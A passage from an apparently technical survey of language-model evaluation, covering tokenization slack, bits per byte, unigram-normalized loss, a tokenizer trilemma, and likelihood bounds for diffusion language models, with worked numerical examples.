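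The usual score is still a valid code length. A compression program that always uses the tokenizer's own sequence needs 1.74 bits for "ab", because it reserves space for a two-token version that never occurs. The inequality behind the KL divergence also holds, since it requires only that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. The usual score therefore measures how well the model and its tokenizer together compress text. Evaluating the model as a distribution over strings requires the full sum.

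The difference can affect a comparison if one model has more slack than the other. A model whose only tokens are single bytes allows only one sequence for each text, so it has no slack. The usual score therefore puts an ordinary token model at a slight disadvantage against it.

### How large the slack is

Nobody can add up all the token sequences of a long text, but random sampling can estimate the sum. The method, importance sampling, draws token sequences from some convenient distribution *Q*, divides the model's probability for each sequence by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results:

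$$P(S)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(T)}{Q(T)}\right]$$

In the "ab" example, suppose *Q* draws the single token 80% of the time and the pair 20%. The two ratios are 0.30/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32, the correct sum. The method needs fewer samples when *Q* is closer to the model's relative probabilities for the different tokenizations. With too few samples, the estimate tends to miss part of the probability and understate the slack.

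Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained one model on English news and another on German news. They used a tokenizer that can itself assign probabilities to alternative sequences, and took 128 different sequences for each test document. They divided every total by the number of words between spaces, so the number of tokens in a sequence did not affect the result. The table shows their lowest estimate for each text:

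| Test text | Word-level perplexity, usual score | Word-level perplexity, estimated sum | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news, same source as training | 22.62 | 22.56 | 0.3% |
| English news, another collection | 37.09 | 36.88 | 0.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 0.8% |
| English scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | 1.9% |
| German news, same source as training | 37.16 | 37.08 | 0.2% |
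| German Wikipedia | 66.08 | 65.63 | 0.7% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | 0.9% |

The slack was greatest on the texts the models predicted worst. Cao and Rimell take this as evidence that the tokenizer works poorly on unfamiliar text, and they argue that evaluators should report the sum. The practical gain seems small, since the 1.9% reduction in perplexity they report on scientific abstracts is only 0.03 bits per word out of 7.5, or about 0.4% of the log loss.

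The estimates are also hard to make accurately. When the samples did not always include the tokenizer's own sequence, the estimated perplexity on German web pages rose to 207, above the usual score of 194. That estimate is too high, because the true sum includes the tokenizer's sequence and so cannot give a higher perplexity than that sequence alone. Part of the difficulty is that the model was trained on text that split each word in one way. On the news test set, a repeated word had an average loss of 2.59 if it was split into the same tokens as before, but 16.69 if it was split differently. Cao and Rimell got better estimates by splitting each word the same way throughout a document. On the scientific abstracts, only about five of the 128 sequences contributed much to the sum.

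Chirkova and colleagues extended the test to models with more common kinds of tokenizer, which do not assign probabilities to alternatives. Their method uses the language model itself to choose among the possible sequences, one block of text at a time, where a block is roughly a word. They drew 30 sequences for each passage of 800 tokens, normally with 100 passages per dataset. They tested GPT-2, an English model with about 125 million parameters, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion. Some of their results were:

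| Model and text | Bits per character, usual score | Bits per character, estimated sum | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, transcribed speeches | 0.9022 | 0.9002 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |
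| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.6053 | 0.5993 | 0.98% |

The slack, as a percentage of the log loss, was below 0.5% in about half of the 16 combinations of model and text, and never reached 2%. The largest value is about five times Cao and Rimell's largest. Long, rare words probably account for much of the slack. On Wikipedia, GPT-2 almost always gave the tokenizer's own sequence the highest probability for common words such as "larger", but often gave another sequence a higher probability for words such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

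On the transcribed speeches, BLOOM leads GPT-2 by 0.121 bits per character under the usual score and by 0.103 under the estimated sum, so accounting for the slack removes about 15% of the lead but does not change the ranking. Slack is more likely to change the ranking when the lead is small. The BPE and SuperBPE models of Liu and colleagues differed by only 0.2% in bits per byte, well within the range of slack that Chirkova and colleagues found. Without an estimate of the sum for both models, that result is best read as a tie. The 2.5% lead in the 1,000-byte example is larger than any slack in Chirkova and colleagues' results.

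Later work computes exact probabilities for individual bytes. This is difficult because a token can extend past the end of a string. In the "raining" example, the tokens "rain" and "raining" each had a probability of 1/16. Both begin with "rain", so if no other token does, the probability that the text begins with those four letters is 1/8. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) uses the term "cover encodings" for token sequences that contain the whole string and whose last token starts inside it. The sum of their probabilities is the probability that a text begins with that string. Dividing this sum by the corresponding sum for the string without its last byte gives the probability of that byte. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) addresses the same kind of problem for characters.

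Byte probabilities let an evaluator compare two models at every point in a text, even where their token boundaries differ. They do not remove the slack, however, because the cover encodings include only sequences that the tokenizer can produce. A complete text with its end marked has only one such sequence, so its byte losses add up to the usual total token loss.

### Conversion or a shared vocabulary

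In their guidelines for Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues state that dividing by bytes "partially addresses" the problem of different vocabularies but that "fixing the vocabulary is preferable". One reason is that the measured likelihood omits any probability a model gives to other token sequences for the same text. They acknowledge that this effect is typically below 0.5%, so on its own it is a weak argument against bits per byte.

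A better argument for a shared tokenizer is that it lets models train on the same sequences in the same order. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into training sequences with a fixed number of tokens. Different tokenizers put the cuts in different places, so the sequences differ even if the documents are identical. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fix the tokenizer, the sequence length and the random shuffling. None of the four earlier benchmarks they compare with Paloma required a fixed vocabulary.

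A shared vocabulary may suit one model's training data better than another's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a tokenizer built from the wrong kind of text raised perplexity by as much as 20%, compared with one built from the users' own text. Their models had only 14 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so the effect may be smaller in large models. But a comparison of two training corpora could still favour the one that more closely resembles the text used to build the shared tokenizer. Researchers who want to know which tokenizer is better can't use a shared vocabulary, so their only option is to convert each model's loss to a common unit.

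Even after conversion, the effect of a new vocabulary can be hard to separate from that of other changes. For their later experiments, Hutchins and colleagues replaced the T5 vocabulary with one of the same size, built from the training books. The new vocabulary had a higher loss per token but produced fewer tokens, and they report, without giving a figure, that its word-level perplexity was "slightly better". For the same experiments, they also changed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the model adjusts during training, and this brought a significant improvement. Comparing results from before and after the switch would therefore not isolate the effect of the vocabulary.

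They kept the new vocabulary and schedule fixed when they tested their recurrent design against a standard one at larger sizes. At 650 million parameters, the recurrent design lowered word-level perplexity by about 10%, from 31.5 to 28.5. A researcher who changed the vocabulary or schedule along with the design could easily credit the design with an improvement those changes caused.

Bits per byte or word-level perplexity can show which of two finished systems better predicts a set of books, provided that both systems meet the conditions on the text and the gap is larger than the likely slack. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that published perplexities "cannot be meaningfully compared" unless researchers control every other variable, which is too strict for this purpose. Finding out whether the better system owes its lead to its design, its vocabulary or its training requires experiments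 that change one of these at a time.

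## Whether any score is neutral between tokenizers

In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) call bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers because the byte count is a property of the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the total log loss still depends on the tokenizer, even when the model has learned nothing.

### A test with untrained models

Their test pairs each tokenizer with an untrained model and compares the models' scores. If a score were neutral between tokenizers, it would be the same for all of these models, because none has learned more than another. A uniform predictor stands in for the untrained model. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, its loss is log₂ *V* bits per token.

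Loss per token fails the test, because the smallest vocabulary always has the lowest loss. In bits per byte, on a text of *B* bytes and *N* tokens, a uniform predictor scores

$$\frac{L}{B}=\frac{N}{B}\times\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte and raises the cost of each token. Nothing forces the two changes to cancel.

Two models that have learned nothing, and so give every token equal probability, can still get different scores in bits per byte if their vocabularies differ. With a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, each token takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so the score is 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each on the test text, each token takes 16 bits, so the score is 4 bits per byte.

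BPE gets its advantage from picking its tokens from real text, not from the size of its vocabulary. A uniform model over all 65,536 possible pairs of bytes also needs 16 bits per token, but each token covers two bytes, so it scores 8 bits per byte again. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the score is the same for blocks of any fixed length. There are more than four billion possible four-byte strings, and BPE keeps only common ones, so a uniform model over its vocabulary already favours ordinary text. Unusual text needs more bits, up to 16 bits per byte for a passage that the tokenizer had to split into single bytes.

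Real networks start from random weights, so their first predictions are not exactly uniform. The difference is small under μP, a method of scaling a network's weights and learning rates with its size, and under μP's successors. If the raw scores a network gives the tokens vary randomly with variance *s*², the expected loss is about ln *V* + *s*²/2 nats per token. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's example of a network 4,096 units wide, the second term adds 0.0045 bits to a loss of 15 bits per token.

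### Where the lowest score falls

To measure the effect on real text, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a BPE tokenizer on 10 GB of English web pages, up to a vocabulary of 1,048,576 tokens. They then counted the tokens in about 1 GB of other pages from the same source. Each smaller vocabulary consists of the first merges on the same list, so they had an exact count for every size from 256 upwards. They repeated this for four other languages and for computer code:

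| Text | Vocabulary size with the lowest score | Lowest bits per byte | Bits per byte at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese | none found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

The largest vocabulary size was 262,144 for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the rest. A vocabulary of only the 256 single bytes would give a score of 8 in every row.

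In English, the average token at the minimum covers about 4.5 bytes and takes 14.6 bits. At the largest size it covers 5.1 bytes and takes 20 bits, so the text needs 12% fewer tokens but each one takes 37% more bits.

The Hindi minimum probably has more to do with the tokenizer than with the language. Before any merging, a rule taken from GPT-2 splits the text into words, but it does not count Hindi vowel signs as letters. It therefore cuts most Hindi words into short pieces, and BPE cannot merge across the cuts. Increasing the vocabulary from 504 to 262,144 lengthens the average Hindi token only from 3.5 to 4.0 bytes.

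SuperBPE, which can merge across spaces, has a large advantage in this test. In the English experiment, Schaeffer and Koyejo allowed such merges once the vocabulary had reached 262,144 tokens. Beyond that point, SuperBPE scored lower than BPE at every size they compared, and at 1,048,576 tokens the gap was 1.74 bits per byte. SuperBPE's score was lowest at about 34 million tokens, far larger than any practical vocabulary. With the 200,000-token tokenizers that Liu and colleagues released, the gap between untrained models was 0.88 bits per byte.

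### What training does to the head start

Such a head start can disappear completely with training. Based on the tokenizers' bytes per token, uniform models would have scored 3.95 bits per byte with BPE and 2.89 with SuperBPE. The two 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained both scored about 0.75, with SuperBPE very slightly worse. Adding the head start back to "correct" the scores of trained models would therefore be a mistake.

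Perfect models have the same expected bits per byte whatever their tokenizer, because their expected total loss is the entropy of the text, which lossless tokenization does not change. Real models fall between untrained and perfect models, and changing the tokenizer can raise or lower their scores.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) expected that with a larger vocabulary, the shorter sequences and the harder choice of each token would compensate for each other. They trained small models on Wikipedia text and used them to compress a larger sample. A model with 200,000 parameters compressed it to 22.9% of its size with single-character tokens and to 19.3% with a vocabulary of 20,000 BPE tokens. A model with 6.4 million parameters did better with characters, at 13.6%, than with BPE, at 16.4%. Bits per byte should reflect these differences, since they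 are real differences in how well the systems compress text, but they also show that the best tokenizer for one model may not be the best for another.

### The unigram-normalized loss

Another way to compare vocabularies is to measure each model against a simple baseline that uses the same tokenizer. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, chose a unigram model, which predicts every token by its overall frequency and ignores the context. If *u*(*t*) is the frequency of token *t*, the loss version of their score is

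$$\mathcal{L}_u=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})}{u(t_n)}$$

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and a model gives it a probability of 50% in one place where it occurs. The ratio of the model's probability to the token's frequency is 10, so this token contributes −3.3 bits. Lower scores are better, and a model that gains nothing from context scores zero.

Roh and colleagues argue that the score is independent of vocabulary size. They imagine replacing a word with two interchangeable words, so that the first appears with probability β and the second with probability 1 − β. The first word's frequency and the probability the model gives it are both β times those of the original word. The β cancels, so the score stays the same, while ordinary perplexity goes up. The argument is correct, but it only covers changes that keep the number of tokens in the text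 the same. It does not cover a tokenizer that merges "rain" and "ing" into "raining", which reduces the number of tokens.

The effect of the token count is easy to see after splitting the logarithm. Let *L* be the model's total loss and *L*ᵤ that of the unigram model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_u=\frac{L-L_u}{N}=\frac{B}{N}\left(\frac{L}{B}-\frac{L_u}{B}\right)$$

The unigram-normalized loss is the difference between the model's bits per byte and the unigram model's, multiplied by the number of bytes per token. All three quantities depend on the tokenizer, and multiplying by bytes per token reintroduces the division by tokens that bits per byte was meant to avoid.

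Suppose the unigram models for Models A and B in the 1,000-byte example have total losses of 2,500 and 2,300 bits, and that a developer then improves Model A by 100 bits:

| Model | Total log loss (bits) | Unigram log loss (bits) | Tokens | Bits per byte | Unigram-normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.80 | −6.8 |
| B | 800 | 2,300 | 200 | 0.80 | −7.5 |
| A, improved | 700 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.70 | −7.2 |

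Model B has the best unigram-normalized loss, even though the improved Model A needs an eighth fewer bits for the same text.

### How a correlation of 0.989 became 0.057

The choice of score has affected practical advice. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, used the unigram-normalized loss to estimate how large a model's vocabulary should be. They concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies, and that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 should have had at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. To support the score, they reported that its correlation with bits per character was 0.989. Bits per character ranks models on a given text in the same order as bits per byte.

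That correlation pools models of six sizes, from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. Larger models do better on both scores, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Four invented results show how:

| Model size | Vocabulary | Bits per character | Unigram-normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | First | 1.20 | −3.5 |
| Small | Second | 1.18 | −3.4 |
| Large | First | 0.95 | −4.6 |
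| Large | Second | 0.93 | −4.5 |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.986. Yet at each size, the second vocabulary does better on bits per character and the first does better on unigram-normalized loss. Subtracting each size's average from its two results removes the effect of size, and the correlation becomes −1.

Schaeffer and Koyejo did the same with the real results. They read the 56 points off the published graph and matched each to its model size. Within a single size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted each size's average, the correlation over all 56 points was 0.057. The two scores also led to different choices of vocabulary. Bits per character was lowest at every model size with the largest vocabulary in the experiment, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

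This is strong evidence against treating the scores as interchangeable, since the experiment was designed to compare vocabularies at a fixed model size. Tao and colleagues also show that their score improves as performance on practical tasks improves, while loss per token gets worse. That is a good reason to prefer their score to loss per token, but they did not run the same comparison with bits per character.

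### The tokenizer trilemma

A better formula cannot solve the problem completely, because Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once. They define a model's predictions as the probabilities that the model and its tokenizer together give to whole texts.

- **Only the truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model that predicts the true distribution of the texts has a better expected score than any model with different predictions.
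- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenizers split the text.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same expected score under every tokenizer, whatever texts the evaluator uses.

The proof takes two lossless tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. For example, a language might have four possible texts, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". The first tokenizer has the tokens "a" and "b", so its untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. The second tokenizer also has the token "ab". Each of its three tokens has a probability of 1/3, which gives "ab" 1/3 and the other texts 1/9 each. These add up to 2/3, because the model also gives probability to sequences that the tokenizer never produces for these texts, such as "a" followed by "b". The proof therefore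 rescales the untrained model to the possible texts, giving "ab" a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

Because the first tokenizer is lossless, a model that uses it can always copy the predictions of the second untrained model. At each step, the copy gives a possible next token a probability equal to the total probability of texts that continue with that token, divided by the total probability of texts that begin with the tokens so far. Here, texts that start with "a" have a total probability of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so the copy gives a first "a" a probability of 2/3. After "a", it gives "b" a probability of (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4. The probability of "ab" is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, the same as in the second model, and the probabilities of the other three texts also match.

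Finally, suppose the true distribution is the one that the first untrained model predicts, with a probability of 1/4 for each text. Only the true distribution gets the best score, so the first untrained model beats the copy. The copy makes the same predictions as the second untrained model, so those two get the same score. The first untrained model therefore beats the second, which means untrained models do not tie. Any score with the first two properties must lack the third.

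The first untrained model needs an average of 2 bits per text, and the second needs 2.19. If "ab" instead made up half of the texts and the others a sixth each, the first would still need 2 bits, but the second would need only 1.79. Which tokenizer lets an untrained model use fewer bits therefore depends on how common each text is.

The theorem assumes that texts have a fixed length and that the model is flexible enough to make the copy, which a particular small network might not be. Dropping either assumption is unlikely to make a neutral score possible. Two untrained models with different predictions are not equally good at predicting a given text, so a score that reflects predictions accurately has to rate them differently.

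### Which question each score answers

Loss per token has only the first property. Bits per byte has the first two, and scores that subtract a baseline have the first and third.

| Score | Property it lacks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or perplexity per token | Same predictions, same score; untrained models tie | Which of two models with the same tokenizer predicts the text better? |
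| Bits per byte | Untrained models tie | Which model and tokenizer together encode the text in fewer bits? |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's score | Same predictions, same score | How far has each model moved from its own starting point? |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Same predictions, same score | How much does each model gain per token from using context? |

The last two questions are legitimate, but their answers can mislead anyone choosing between finished systems. Compared with their untrained scores, the two 8-billion-parameter models improve by 3.20 bits per byte for BPE and 2.14 for SuperBPE. By that measure the BPE model learned about 50% more, yet the two systems predict text almost equally well.

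Schaeffer and Koyejo acknowledge that people who use bits per byte often want what it measures, the combined performance of the tokenizer and the network. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), for example, looks for the token length and model size that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. A developer with that budget has no reason to care whether the gain came from the tokenizer or the network.

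Their main experiments also avoid the untrained-model objection. They trained 988 models that read and predict single bytes but group the bytes into longer units internally. An untrained model of this kind would score about 8 bits per byte however long the units are. At one of the computing budgets they tested, the best ratio of training data to model size for these models was about 62 bytes per parameter. The best ratio for models with ordinary tokenizers was about 59. A head start from the vocabulary therefore cannot explain that finding.

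Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that the best token length falls slowly as the computing budget grows, which conflicts with the advice to give larger models larger vocabularies. They offer an explanation, although Schaeffer and Koyejo describe the conflict as unexplained. Tao and colleagues lengthened tokens by enlarging the vocabulary, and every token in the vocabulary needs its own parameters. Those parameters take up a smaller share of a larger model, so larger vocabularies become more attractive as models grow. This explanation is plausible, though the difference between the two scores may also have contributed to the conflict.

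A deeper reply to the trilemma is that the tokenizer is part of the model. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that tokenization is a core modelling decision, not a preprocessing step. BPE learns its vocabulary from gigabytes of text, so a uniform model over that vocabulary is only partly untrained. Schaeffer and Koyejo acknowledge this: "The model has learned nothing, but the pair has." If an evaluator wants to judge the model and tokenizer together, there is no reason two untrained models should tie, so a score does not need the third property.

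Bits per byte is therefore the best of these scores for comparing complete systems, but it is not neutral between tokenizers. This matters most to a researcher who wants to measure the network's contribution alone, or who compares tokenizers after a very short training run, when some of the head start may remain.

Bits per byte also leaves out the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues calculate a stricter code length that adds the model's parameters to the compressed text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, but including the model brings the total to about 140 times the original size. A large vocabulary can account for much of a small model's size. The smallest design with an ordinary tokenizer that Limisiewicz and colleagues describe has 107 million parameters, and its BPE vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes up 82 million of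 them.

For comparisons between languages, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds bits per sentence on translations of the same text. The choice of unit makes a large difference. Models that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained on six languages together scored 1.101 bits per byte on English and 0.387 on Hindi, which makes Hindi look far easier to predict. But a Hindi translation takes about 2.6 times as many bytes as the English. Multiplying the Hindi score by 2.6 gives about 1.01 bits for the content of one English byte, which shrinks the gap from 65% to 9%.

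## Why a likelihood bound is not a likelihood

Perplexity and bits per byte are both calculated from a model's total log loss on a text. An autoregressive model gives this loss directly, apart from a small error from ignoring other ways to tokenize the same text. Diffusion language models usually give only an upper bound on it. Papers convert this bound to a perplexity and report it beside exact perplexities, sometimes marked with a "≤".

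### How a masked diffusion model writes a text

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source diffusion language models use masked diffusion. One example is LLaDA, which has versions with 8 to 100 billion parameters. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with a mask symbol, and a network learns to predict the missing tokens. To generate a text, the model starts with a mask at every position. The network gives a probability distribution for each masked position, the sampler picks some of the positions and draws tokens for them, and the process repeats with those tokens as context.

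In the basic version, the sampler fills positions in random order. For the two-token text "rain today", suppose the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 in the first position when both positions are masked, then gives "today" 0.5 in the second once "rain" is in place. The probability of writing the text in this order is 0.4. In the reverse order, the network gives "today" 0.2 and then "rain" 0.5, so the probability is 0.1.

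By the chain rule, a single consistent distribution would give the same product in both orders. But the network makes each prediction separately, with no constraint that the products be equal. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) notes that in general they are not equal.

If both orders are equally likely, the model writes "rain today" with a probability of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. The log loss is 2 bits, or 1 bit per token, so the exact perplexity is 2.0. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average runs over every possible order σ:

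$$p(x)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}p(x\mid\sigma)$$

A sampler can fill in ten tokens in about 3.6 million orders. For 1,024 tokens, the number of orders has 2,640 digits, and the network has to make new predictions for each order because the context differs. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are even more possibilities if the sampler can fill in several positions at once.

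The standard calculation avoids that complication by letting the number of steps grow without limit. Two positions then never change at once, so the model fills in one token at a time. The resulting perplexity doesn't measure how well the model writes when it fills in many tokens per step, which is the main appeal of these models.

### From the sum to a bound

The way around the sum is Jensen's inequality. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021) applies this to random orders:

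$$\log p(x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[p(x\mid\sigma)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\log p(x\mid\sigma)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood. Its negative is an upper bound on the log loss and therefore gives an upper bound on perplexity. The ELBO is also much easier to estimate than the left-hand side. Its negative is a plain average of log losses, so averaging over a few random orders gives an unbiased estimate.

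For "rain today", the log losses in the two orders are 1.32 and 3.32 bits. Their average is 2.32 bits, or 1.16 per token, which gives a perplexity of 2.24 instead of 2.0.

Evaluators often calculate the same quantity in another way. They draw a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability *t*, add up the losses on the masked tokens and divide by *t*. In the example, both tokens are masked with probability *t*². Dividing by *t* leaves *t*, which averages 1/2 over all rates. The cases where only "rain" or only "today" is masked also get an average weight of 1/2 each. The result is half of 0.32 + 2.32 + 1 + 1, or 2.32 bits again. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion* proves that the two calculations agree for texts of any length.

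The two ways of estimating the bound differ in how noisy they are. In *Esoteric Language Models*, Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the bound for one web text 100 times with each method. The estimates averaged 3.25 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.56 when each used ten random maskings, and 3.28 with a standard deviation of 0.03 when each used one complete random order. For an ordinary masked diffusion model, however, a complete order takes one pass through the network for every token.

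### What the slack consists of

Here the bound of 2.32 bits leaves a slack of 0.32 bits, which has an exact interpretation. Suppose someone sees the finished text "rain today" and wants to know in which order the model wrote it. Left to right is four times as likely to produce this text, so its probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The distribution over orders given the text, 80% and 20%, is the posterior. The ELBO weights the two orders equally instead, and the slack is the KL divergence from those equal weights to the posterior:

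$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.8}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.32\text{ bits}$$

The same holds for any model with a hidden variable *z*, meaning something that helps to determine the text but does not appear in it. Let *r*(*z*|*x*) be the distribution that the evaluator uses to draw *z*, called the reference. Since *p*(*x*, *z*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*z*|*x*),

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log\frac{r(z\mid x)}{p(x,z)}\right]}_{\text{bound}}=\underbrace{-\log p(x)}_{\text{log loss}}+\underbrace{D\big(r(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)}_{\text{slack}}$$

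The slack is zero only if the reference equals the posterior. For a masked diffusion model, that means every order gives the text the same probability. A perfect model would have no slack, because its predictions would all come from one distribution. An imperfect model can have a little slack or a lot, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the ELBO an empirically tight substitute for the exact likelihood. That may be true of particular models, but the slack has to be measured for each one.

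Slack in a likelihood bound multiplies the perplexity computed from it. If the bound is loose by 0.1 nats per token, the computed perplexity is about 10.5% too high, whether the true value is 5 or 50.

### Two bounds do not make a ranking

Subtracting one model's bound from another's gives

$$\text{bound}_1-\text{bound}_2=(\text{loss}_1-\text{loss}_2)+(\text{slack}_1-\text{slack}_2)$$

Unlike the entropy of the text, which cancels in a comparison of exact losses, slack belongs to the model and generally does not cancel. In the table, Model C is the one from the example, and the other two are invented rivals scored on the same two tokens:

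| Model | Probability of the text in each order | Perplexity from the ELBO | Exact perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40 and 0.10 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.22 and 0.22 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| E | 0.20 and 0.20 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Model D has the best bound. Its likelihood is better than Model E's but worse than Model C's, even though C and E have the same bound. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from the bounds alone. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the same pair of bounds is compatible with either ranking of two models. The paper adds that this result concerns what the bounds imply and is not evidence that any published ranking is wrong.

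A small difference in slack can be enough to reverse a published ranking. For a collection of web pages, Sahoo and colleagues list perplexity bounds of 25.19 for MDLM, a masked diffusion model, and 27.14 for Duo, which uses a different kind of noise. The gap is 0.075 nats per token. If Duo's slack exceeds MDLM's by more than this, Duo is the better predictor.

### Why slack differs between kinds of model

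The looseness of the bound depends partly on the number of orders in which the tokens can be generated. Block diffusion models write a text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola et al., 2025) shows that the bound is exact for blocks of one token, where there is only one order, and becomes looser as the blocks approach the length of the text. A block of four tokens has 24 orders, and a block of 16 has about 21 trillion. On LM1B, a benchmark of news sentences, the paper's models have perplexity bounds of 30.60 with blocks of 16 and 28.23 with blocks of four. The smaller blocks may improve the model's predictions, tighten the bound or do both, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

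The gap between diffusion and autoregressive models can also come from training rather than a loose bound. With blocks of one token, the bound is exact, but Arriola and colleagues' model first scored a perplexity of 25.56 on LM1B, against 22.88 for an autoregressive model. The cause was noisy training, since masking only half the tokens on average gave the network fewer predictions to learn from. When they masked every token during training, the gap disappeared.

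The type of noise also matters. In masked diffusion, the schedule that sets how quickly tokens become masked doesn't affect the bound, because every order remains equally likely. Uniform-state diffusion models, such as Duo and Google's Gemma Diffusion, replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masks. They start generating from random tokens and can change the same position several times. The hidden variable then includes all the wrong tokens that appeared along the way, so the reference and the posterior are both different kinds of distribution from those in masked diffusion.

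Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* that perplexities are informative within a diffusion family but not comparable across families. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) likewise call comparisons between models with different hidden variables unreliable in *Generative Frontiers*. Staying within a family removes one source of difference but doesn't guarantee that perplexities are comparable. Models C, D and E all belong to the same family, and Jiang and colleagues point out that two trained models can have different slack even when the evaluation code is identical.

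Continuous diffusion models represent each token as a list of numbers and add noise to the numbers. The sum over orders becomes an integral over all possible values:

$$p(x)=\int p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,dz$$

For a text of 1,024 tokens, the hidden variable in one such model, LangFlow, consists of 786,432 numbers. The reference is a bell curve around the numbers that represent the actual text. When Jiang and colleagues made this curve 1% narrower without changing the model, the perplexity bound rose from 34.73 to 37.45. The model still gave the text the same probability, so the change in the bound came from the evaluation.

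The original width was the best of the seven they tried, but the slack could still be large. If the curve is centred in the wrong place, the best width can stay the same however large the error is. In other continuous models, the reference is a trained network. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one that converts text into hidden variables and plays no part in the model's definition of *p*(*x*). Replacing only that network would change the bound without changing how well the model predicts text.

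### What a bound can prove

A bound can still prove that a diffusion model is better than a rival with an exact score. If the rival's exact perplexity is 20 and the diffusion model's bound is 19, the diffusion model's true perplexity is at most 19, so it predicts the text better. If the bound is 21, the true perplexity might be 18 or 20.9, so the comparison is inconclusive. On LM1B, Sahoo and colleagues report a bound of 31.78 for MDLM and an exact perplexity of 22.83 for an autoregressive model. Those two figures alone do not prove that the autoregressive model is better, because MDLM's true perplexity could be below 22.83.

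The ELBO gives an upper bound on a diffusion model's perplexity, so it can prove that the model is better than an autoregressive one if the bound is low enough. Proving that the diffusion model is worse would require a lower bound on its perplexity, which the method in *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) provides. *TUBE* is right that the ELBO has this limitation, but it goes too far in saying that the ELBO alone cannot support rigorous comparisons with autoregressive models.

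The proof also depends on how accurately the bound is computed. Evaluators estimate it from random draws, and the estimate can fall below the true loss by chance. For continuous models, numerical errors can also raise or lower the result. A diffusion model's lead therefore has to be larger than the likely error, and both models still have to meet the usual conditions on text, tokens and context.

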